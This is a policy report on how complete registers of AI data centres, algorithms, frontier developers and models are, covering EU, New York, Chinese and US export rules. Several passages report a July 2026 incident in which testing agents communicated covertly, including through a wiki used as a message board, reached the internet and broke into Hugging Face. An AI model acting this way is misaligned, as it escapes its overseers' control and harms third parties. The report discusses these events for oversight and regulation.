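Satellite images don't depend on the developer's co-operation. Epoch AI combines them with building permits to track large AI data centres, including their power capacity and construction dates. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

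Satellite images are a fairly good check on a register of clusters, since a very large data centre is hard to hide during construction. They are much less useful for checking a register of models, because the same building might be used to train one large model, run a thousand small experiments or answer customers' questions.

A cloud provider's records are the best check on a developer's return. The provider knows how many chips a customer rented, which type they were and for how long, so an official using the second formula would lack only the utilisation. If utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the official could estimate the maximum size of a run to within about a quarter either way. The records would also show large rentals by customers that had sent no return, so they could almost serve as the second list that registrars needed. But Google DeepMind trains its models on its parent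 company's chips, so no independent provider has records of its use.

Belfield suggests that the largest data centres should give auditors detailed but anonymous usage reports. He also describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing. Inspectors could then compare their findings with the usage reports. These were still proposals in 2024, when Belfield was writing.

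Governments have gone further with identity checks, but for export control rather than to test developers' returns. Under a January 2026 rule on advanced American chips sold to China and Macau, the importer must check the identity of its own customers and users and prevent barred organisations from using the chips, even remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

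### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years American export controls applied to chips but not to renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

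A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

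The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

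Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres working as one system count together, and that a later change of customer can also require a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. To comply, an operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and add up the computing power they use. The operator would need the same information to confirm a developer's return.

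The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of buyers passing them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports are the rule's closest equivalent to a chip register, because they require a continuing record of where chips go. But they cover only exempt shipments to those five countries, and the rule on remote access covers only certain foreign customers, so neither gives officials a record of an American developer renting chips in the United States from an American cloud provider.

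## How complete recent registers of algorithms and data centres are

The registers of frontier developers and models now in force are very new, so the best evidence of how well such registers work comes from slightly older ones. In the past few years, governments have begun to list data centres and the algorithms that public bodies use, and New York City has made employers publish audits of their hiring software. Most of these schemes have large gaps, mainly because officials did not know how many entries to expect, those required to report could often decide for themselves whether the rules covered them, and those who failed to report faced few consequences.

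### Europe's data centres

The European Union's reporting scheme for data centres is probably the closest existing scheme to a register of compute clusters. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators must report every year on the energy and water use of any data centre with more than 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed about 23 megawatts, far above this threshold. The first returns were due on 15 September 2024, even in countries that had not yet written the directive into national law, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the operators' trade association, EUDCA.

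Consultants checked the returns for the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). By June 2025 they had returns from 770 data centres, 35 per cent of the 2,199 they estimated the EU to have. England's register, by comparison, missed fewer than one birth in ten in the early 1840s. The share varied enormously between countries:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Data centres that reported | Share |
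|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Some of the causes were common start-up problems. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it, and operators had technical problems uploading many returns at once.

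Colocation is a more lasting problem. Colocation operators supply space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, and their sites made up 54 per cent of those that reported. The operators often do not know what the servers are doing, and their contracts may forbid them to share what they do know. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises the industry, called the duty to collect this information from tenants "unworkable". A register of training runs would have the same problem, because a colocation operator, unlike a cloud provider, may know little more than how much electricity a customer uses.

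Many of the returns that did arrive contained impossible figures. The consultants divided each site's yearly electricity use by its capacity to find how many hours it would have to run at full load. For 183 sites the result was missing or implausible, often below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. After several checks of this kind, they judged the data from 77 per cent of the participating sites reliable. The Commission therefore had reliable returns from only about 27 per cent of the estimated total.

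### Totals that nobody had

The 35 per cent figure is uncertain because no member state could say how many data centres it had. The consultants relied mainly on a commercial directory to which operators submit their own entries, and added figures from trade associations. The directory misses some data centres, which makes coverage look too high. It also lists sites below 500 kilowatts, most of which did not have to report, and this makes coverage look too low.

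Only 608 of the 770 sites reported a capacity above the threshold. Coverage was 28 per cent if all 2,199 data centres were above it, and about 55 per cent if only half were. The consultants had no way to choose between such figures and said they could not assess the scheme's success more accurately.

The same uncertainty affects the newer Dutch figures. The Netherlands published returns from 104 data centres in 2025, 24 more than the year before, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Three estimates of the country's total are 184, 194 and 289, so coverage was between 36 and 57 per cent.

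When officials don't know which sites exist, their statistics suffer and they can't send reminders to the operators. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office, began by drawing up a list. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) announced that it had identified 196 companies running data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and would ask each for the energy use of at least one site.

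These pilot surveys can test the questions but can't show how much electricity data centres use nationally. They are voluntary, which the EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren was a condition of the clearance it used. The agency had moved faster in 2024, when it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners. According to the news-agency reporter Kearney, it halted that survey after two companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive. The agency planned to finish the pilots by 30 September 2026 and then develop a compulsory survey with public consultation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), a slower route that may be easier to defend in court.

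### Deciding whether the rules apply

Unlike data centres, algorithms are not easy to define, and the body filling in the register's form usually decides for itself whether it has any to list.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a register in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. It began as a voluntary scheme in 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory for central government. By April 2026 it had 125 records. The article *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the government had met its target, which was to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every tool that departments had identified as within the rules by March 2025.

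That is coverage of 100 per cent, but only of a list that the departments drew up themselves. A tool that a department overlooked or judged outside the rules was missing from both the register and the list. The target also excluded the many public bodies attached to departments.

The Dutch register had a more independent check, by the Netherlands Court of Audit. In February 2023 the minister for digitalisation promised that the register would include information on every government algorithm by the end of the year, according to Compact's *Beyond transparency*. In 2024 the court asked 70 government organisations what AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433, of which only 5 per cent were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

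Some of the systems did not have to be in the register, so 5 per cent is not its true coverage. But even if none of the 167 systems that were still experiments belonged there, the share among the rest would have been at most about 8 per cent. The auditors' list may also have been incomplete, since it came from the organisations' own answers. It was still far more complete than the register, perhaps because an auditor's direct question is harder to ignore than a general instruction to publish.

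American federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 inventories for 2022 and found that only five were complete. The other 15 had missing or wrong information, and two listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO mostly checked what the agencies had written about the uses they listed, so its audit could not show how many uses they had left out.

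The lists have grown quickly since then. The number of listed uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The number across the government rose from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies were certainly using more AI, and some were probably also reporting it better, but the totals don't show how much of the growth came from each.

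The 2025 American inventories came from 56 agencies, which listed an average of 64 uses each. In Britain, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies, fewer than two each. American agencies are larger, but much of the difference must come from the rules about what to list. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) defines which tools need a record and lets bodies protect sensitive information. A narrow definition is reasonable if the aim is to inform citizens about decisions that affect them, but it makes the length of a register a poor guide to how much AI a government uses.

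### Silence without consequences

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a penalty achieves little if nobody looks for breaches. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool. Those who don't can face civil penalties, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But the city has no list of employers that use such tools. The law is also limited to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that its own software doesn't qualify.

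The state's Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Thirty-two companies are too few to give a rate for the whole city, but the gap between the two reviews is hard to explain except by poor checking. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

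Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because job applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them. In a statement reposted on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore harder to catch than one that posted a faulty audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

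The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet without fossil fuels, wrote in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for operators who failed to report to the European data-centre scheme.

Operators can also submit a return but leave important boxes empty. In the Dutch data for 2025, operators gave no figures for total and computing energy use at 27 per cent of the sites. Those sites had 48 per cent of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the rest. The scheme was meant to measure electricity use, but it lacked figures for some of the largest consumers. A register of compute clusters with the same gap would have better data on small clusters than on large ones.

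Companies can benefit from incomplete reporting. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE opposed minimum performance standards in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), partly because there was no robust data on which to base them. That objection is technically fair, but if regulators accept it, operators who dislike the standards have a reason to report late or badly.

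### What raised coverage

Compulsion clearly increased the number of records published in Britain. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous twelve months. The scheme had therefore collected only six in its first two years or so.

The order to publish did not work by itself, though. The Open Government Partnership notes that departments needed time and help to search through large amounts of information for their tools. The central team worked with departments' chief data officers to map the tools and complete the entries. The government then set a deadline for a fixed list of tools, so central officials could see which records were missing and follow them up. The general duty to publish had not given them specific records to pursue. Nobody has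 measured how much each step contributed.

The Dutch algorithm register has also grown, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The number of participating organisations rose much more slowly, from 471 to 507. Most of the growth therefore probably came from existing participants registering more of their algorithms, and nobody knows how many they have yet to register.

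Germany's high share may be partly due to a 2023 national law that requires data centres of 300 kilowatts or more to report. The Dutch increase of 24 sites could simply reflect a second year of practice.

These gains are a poor guide to what companies will do. A minister can order a department to search its files, auditors can question it directly, and it has no competitors to hide information from. Companies have more ways to resist, and the cryptocurrency miners went to court. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE secured a clause keeping the returns of individual data centres confidential. But governments rarely punish themselves. The US Small Business Administration posted its 2025 inventory two months late, and this was its first public list of its AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use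 case reporting, GAO finds*.

Confidentiality is usually defended on the grounds that companies will report more freely if their rivals can't read the returns, but the European evidence for this is mixed. Most data centres on the consultants' list sent nothing in the first round, even though the clause protected them. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that worries about confidentiality also compromised the second round. The Netherlands published more openly than any other member state and still received more returns than before, but openness may be one reason why so many large sites left out their energy use. Openness also let outsiders discover these omissions. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked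 the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), drafted in March, would tighten the reporting timetable and drop the data-traffic questions that had caused operators difficulty. It would also change the confidentiality clause so that the reporting system could automatically turn each site's return into a public label rating its energy and water use. The Commission formally proposed the rating scheme on 21 September 2026, subject to two months' scrutiny by the Parliament and the member states. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027. The Commission also plans to propose minimum standards in the second quarter of that year, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

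A label gives data centre operators a reason to report, much as a birth certificate gives parents a reason to register a birth. A birth certificate is useful whatever details it records, but the operator of an inefficient data centre may be better off with no label than with a bad one. The incentive will therefore be weakest for the sites that regulators most want to know about, unless customers or later laws require a label.

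## The registers of AI developers and models now in force

Frontier AI should be easier to register than data centres or government algorithms, because few companies can afford to develop it. Three official schemes now cover it. The European Union requires developers to notify it of individual models, New York State is registering developers, and China lists the services companies offer to its public.

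| | European Union | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | A large developer | An algorithm or a generative AI service |
| Trigger | Over 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or a decision by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | A public service that could influence opinion |
| Deadline | Two weeks | 1 January 2027, with renewal every two years | Ten working days after launch for algorithms; in practice before launch for generative AI |
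| Office | The European Commission's AI Office | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices |
| Checks | Requests for information and tests of models | No routine audit | Official review of documents and test results |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1,000 a day for not filing | Suspension of the service, and small fines |
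| Public view | A list of models, apparently still unpublished | The names of developers that have filed | Names of services and providers, with filing numbers |

### Europe's two-week notification

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

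Notification can therefore be due before the model exists. Suppose a cluster performs 10^24 operations a day on a training run planned to last 60 days. The developer knows from the plan that the model will reach the threshold after ten days, so the two-week notification period arguably begins before training does.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It still has to notify, so the Commission should hear even about models that pose no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification.

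The Commission can also add a model that nobody has reported, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model is below the compute threshold. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. English registrars likewise had to look for births that parents had not reported, though they could go from house to house.

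Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify took effect. In September the Commission would not tell journalists which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Trade secrecy is a poor reason to leave out a model that anyone can buy, since listing it would reveal little more than that its training compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP.

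Secrecy is a more natural concern for models used only internally, but the European duty may not cover them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap because a model can be dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

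An incident in July 2026 showed that the gap matters. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents found a way to communicate, got on to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model.

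The wording of Article 52 suggests that the duty to notify begins before a model goes on sale, since requiring advance notice would otherwise make little sense. But a developer that never intends to sell a model in Europe can reasonably argue that it does not have to report that model.

### The first requests for information

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers who ignored these rules. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and restrict or recall it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, and the Commission can fine a company even for giving a misleading answer.

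The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. These could bring in reports about models that their developers have not disclosed.

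More than 30 developers received requests, according to Cornelißen, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office. Starting with these companies was sensible, because a regulator learns more about its coverage from companies it has not heard from. The Office must also have drawn up its own list of developers to contact, which it could compare with the notifications. It has not published the names. 虎嗅网 includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a formal request.

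The public also learns little about developers' individual reports. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the law's requirement that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Critics have long argued that the AI Office has too few technical staff. In 2025 the Commission said the whole office had more than 125 people, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy. The office does not have to do all the testing itself. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

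More staff would not solve every problem. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still choose many of the definitions behind their returns. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted a refusal to answer as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, but if another developer counted refusals as failures, the results would not be comparable. Swedish officials had the same problem in 1736, when every diocese reported its births and deaths differently.

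Martino Lena's remedy also resembles Sweden's. She wants the Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that each developer has to explain its decision under the same headings. This would improve the contents of the returns, but it would not help the Office find a missing model. To find one, the Office needs only a few facts about each model and more ways of hearing about models from people other than their developers.

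### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The original version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended version uses revenue instead.

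The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only large frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The return, which the law calls a disclosure statement, is mostly about the company. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists its contents:

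- every name under which the developer does business
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its owners, from a 5 per cent stake upwards if the company is private and 50 per cent if it is publicly traded
- for private companies, anyone who held such a stake in the past five years
- three people whom officials can contact.

The list does not include models, training compute or clusters, so a company could train more frontier models without changing its entry. The developer must renew its statement whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes hands, although nothing on the list would identify the model. But the law allows the office to require further information, so officials could add a question about models without new legislation.

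The office in charge is DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new part of the state's financial regulator. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

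DIGIT opened its registration portal seven weeks later, on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it. Neither team has had much time to prepare, but a register of perhaps a dozen companies needs far fewer staff than the General Register Office had at Somerset House. Judging the safety reports that follow will be harder than keeping the register.

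The large developers must share the cost of running the scheme, so DIGIT depends less on each year's state budget than many early statistical offices did. If a few companies pay for their own regulator, they may come to expect some influence over it, but they cannot lawfully withhold the money.

A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year of the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, but those maximums come from a different section, which covers failures such as missing safety documents and unreported incidents.

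The attorney general might argue that an unfiled disclosure statement also counts as a missing document and seek the larger fine. The law also forbids unregistered large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Most companies will probably register because it costs them little and a public refusal would look bad.

### New York's confidential reports

The public will be able to see which developers have filed, but not their contact details. Most of what DIGIT learns about safety will stay confidential.

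Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents too. Every three months, large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries give New York information about unreleased models that the European rules may not provide. The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law.

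From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. With so few developers on the register, readers could often guess which company had a serious incident, so DIGIT may have to leave out most of the detail. Developers would then see little of how their reports are used and, as Sweden's Table Commission recognised, might take less care over them.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident without such harm counts only if the model deceived its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, apparently without injuring anyone. Whether New York would require a report of such an incident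 depends on what counts as deception, so the state's figures could miss some of the events that most worry its politicians.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't have to register. If one reports nothing, DIGIT may not know it exists.

DIGIT could find some of these developers, and list their models, from their websites. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, giving the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. But the report does not have to give training compute, and a developer that wrongly thought its model was below 10^26 would publish no report at all, so nobody could spot the mistake from its website.

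### The proposed second act

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a second bill, which two New York legislators introduced at the end of October 2026. It would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. This spending test would include a company with rich investors and no product, which the present revenue test leaves out even if the company trains some of the largest models in the world.

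The bill would require companies to report quarterly how much of their AI research their own models carry out. Developers would have 72 hours to report a significant rise in a model's risk, which would fill part of the gap in the present definition of an incident. State-licensed examiners, independent of the companies, would check safety practices and risk assessments.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now get much of their information from voluntary disclosures or from employees who risk their careers. He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Licensed examiners would be the strongest check in any of these American laws, if the state can find enough experts who do not depend on the companies for their next job.

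The most contentious part of the bill would let DIGIT limit the compute a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Opponents of AI registers have long warned that registration would lead to stronger controls, and this bill arrived before New York's register had taken effect. Though only a proposal, it makes their warning harder to dismiss. Its supporters can reply that the July incident, not the register, prompted it. A state could hardly limit a company's compute sensibly without first knowing how much the company used, which developers do not have to report in the current return.

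### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, are almost the same as New York's. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. According to Mondaq's comparison, they have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is a danger of imminent death. California has no register of developers. It relies on each company to recognise that the law applies to it, much as New York City relies on employers to recognise that its hiring law applies to them.

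The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027 and requires developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access to internal records could find a frontier model that the developer had failed to mention. But an audit begins only when a company accepts that the law covers it, so audits cannot find a developer that has ignored the law altogether.

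States could learn more by comparing the reports they receive. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would need no new law. An official could then notice that a company had reported an incident to California but not to New York. However, the same company lawyers would probably prepare both reports, so the comparison would catch clerical mistakes better than deliberate omissions.

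### Washington's voluntary access

The federal government has imposed no general reporting duty on developers of frontier models since President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The government's actions soon made this look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in *Lawfare*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

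Officials who can test a model before release may learn far more about it than New York will from a list of addresses, and the threat of export controls may persuade every leading American developer to take part. But developers have no legal duty to take part, and there is no list of those that should, so outsiders cannot calculate the framework's coverage. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *The Information*, a technology news outlet.

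The administration also opposes the states' rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation".

Differences between state rules are so far a weak argument against registration, although fifty different sets of safety tests would be a burden. New York and California use the same compute threshold and revenue test, and a company can fill in New York's form without changing how it builds anything. The clearest conflict is between the two states' reporting deadlines, and a developer can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. New York's law also allows DIGIT to accept reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict.

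An executive order cannot repeal a state law; Congress would have to override the law or a court strike it down. Developers may still file less careful returns while a law's future is uncertain, as they could have done under Biden's order. In the early twentieth century the Census Bureau pressed reluctant states to register more births, whereas the federal government is now pressing states to register less about AI.

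### China's filings

China began registering algorithms in March 2022. The rules cover algorithms that recommend content, such as videos or news, in services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider has ten working days from launch to file the type of algorithm, its use and an assessment of its risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then issues a number that the provider must display, and publishes part of the entry. Rules on synthetic images, sound and text extended the system in January 2023.

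Generative AI has had a second, stricter procedure since August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must assess its security and file with the regulator, in practice before launch. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company should draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and have people check the answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be acceptable. Officials review the results. Much of the testing concerns political content, so a model can pass even if the tests show little about its ability to help with a cyberattack.

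China's register is closer to a licence than to a birth register. A registrar had to enter every genuine birth, but Chinese officials can reject an honest and complete filing because they dislike the model's answers. This power to refuse makes the list more complete in one respect, since a prominent service can't easily operate without an entry. Other companies help to enforce the requirement. Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the 2023 rules took effect, much as an English clergyman asked for a certificate before a burial.

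The Cyberspace Administration reported 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. Provincial offices had registered another 105 applications that used an already filed model. Both lists have grown since. Neither has a compute threshold, so a small customer-service chatbot can have its own entry, and models that a company never offers to the Chinese public do not need one. The totals are therefore not a count of Chinese frontier models.

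### Comparing the registers with an independent list

Europe's register is the best suited to comparison with an outside list because it lists models and has a numerical threshold. Suppose 24 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have been notified to the Commission. The register would appear to cover 73 per cent of them. But many of Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain. If six of the nine unmatched models turned out to be below the threshold, coverage would be 24 of 27, or 89 per cent.

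The Commission could resolve such cases by asking the developers, and could remove models that nobody offers in Europe. Outsiders can't begin the comparison until the Commission publishes its list. Even then, a high result would apply only to models that developers had announced.

New York's register will allow a much simpler check in January 2027. Anyone will be able to list the companies known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations, look up their revenues and see which are missing from the register. Coverage may well be complete within weeks. If one of ten eligible developers were missing, coverage would be 90 per cent, but the developer's name would be more informative than the percentage. Even full coverage of developers would not show how many of their models the state knew about. California's law allows a check on models if somebody collects the reports from developers' websites,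 though developers need not state the compute in those reports either.

For China, a researcher could check whether the most popular chatbots in the app stores have filing numbers. That would measure the register's coverage of public services quite well, but it would show almost nothing about its coverage of large training runs.

The New York register could also be used to check the European one. Any developer on New York's list has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least ten times the compute of the European threshold. If it has released that model in Europe, the model should be on the Commission's list. A company on New York's list with no model on the European list would be a good candidate for the AI Office's next request.

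## Where the census comparison holds and where it fails

A Victorian registrar had to find births in thousands of households, whereas an official in New York could telephone every company likely to belong on the state's AI register in an afternoon. Having so few companies to contact makes an AI register much easier to complete, but most of the other differences between registering births and registering AI models make it harder.

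### A few companies instead of millions of households

Belfield thought international rules for frontier AI could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, because the infrastructure is expensive and visible. By 2030, he wrote, a single training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. His argument relies on progress continuing to depend on more compute. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites let smaller companies catch up, officials will have more developers to find.

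There will also be more models than developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That number is still manageable, given that Somerset House received more than 380 entries per registrar in England and Wales in its first year.

A missing entry matters more in a short register than in a long one. Farr could compare death rates in Leeds and the North Riding even if the registers missed a few deaths, because so few would hardly change the rates. If a register of ten developers omits one, that developer may have the most dangerous model.

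### What counts as one model

A newborn is one person, has one date of birth and cannot be copied. It is much harder to decide what counts as one model. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name covered eight models, the largest about a thousand times the size of the smallest. By 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues, the name could refer to at least fifty.

Models that anyone can download multiply even faster. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Developers made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, 13 by compressing it and five by fine-tuning it. Only about two-thirds of the models on the site had a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, and the cards tended to get shorter with each generation.

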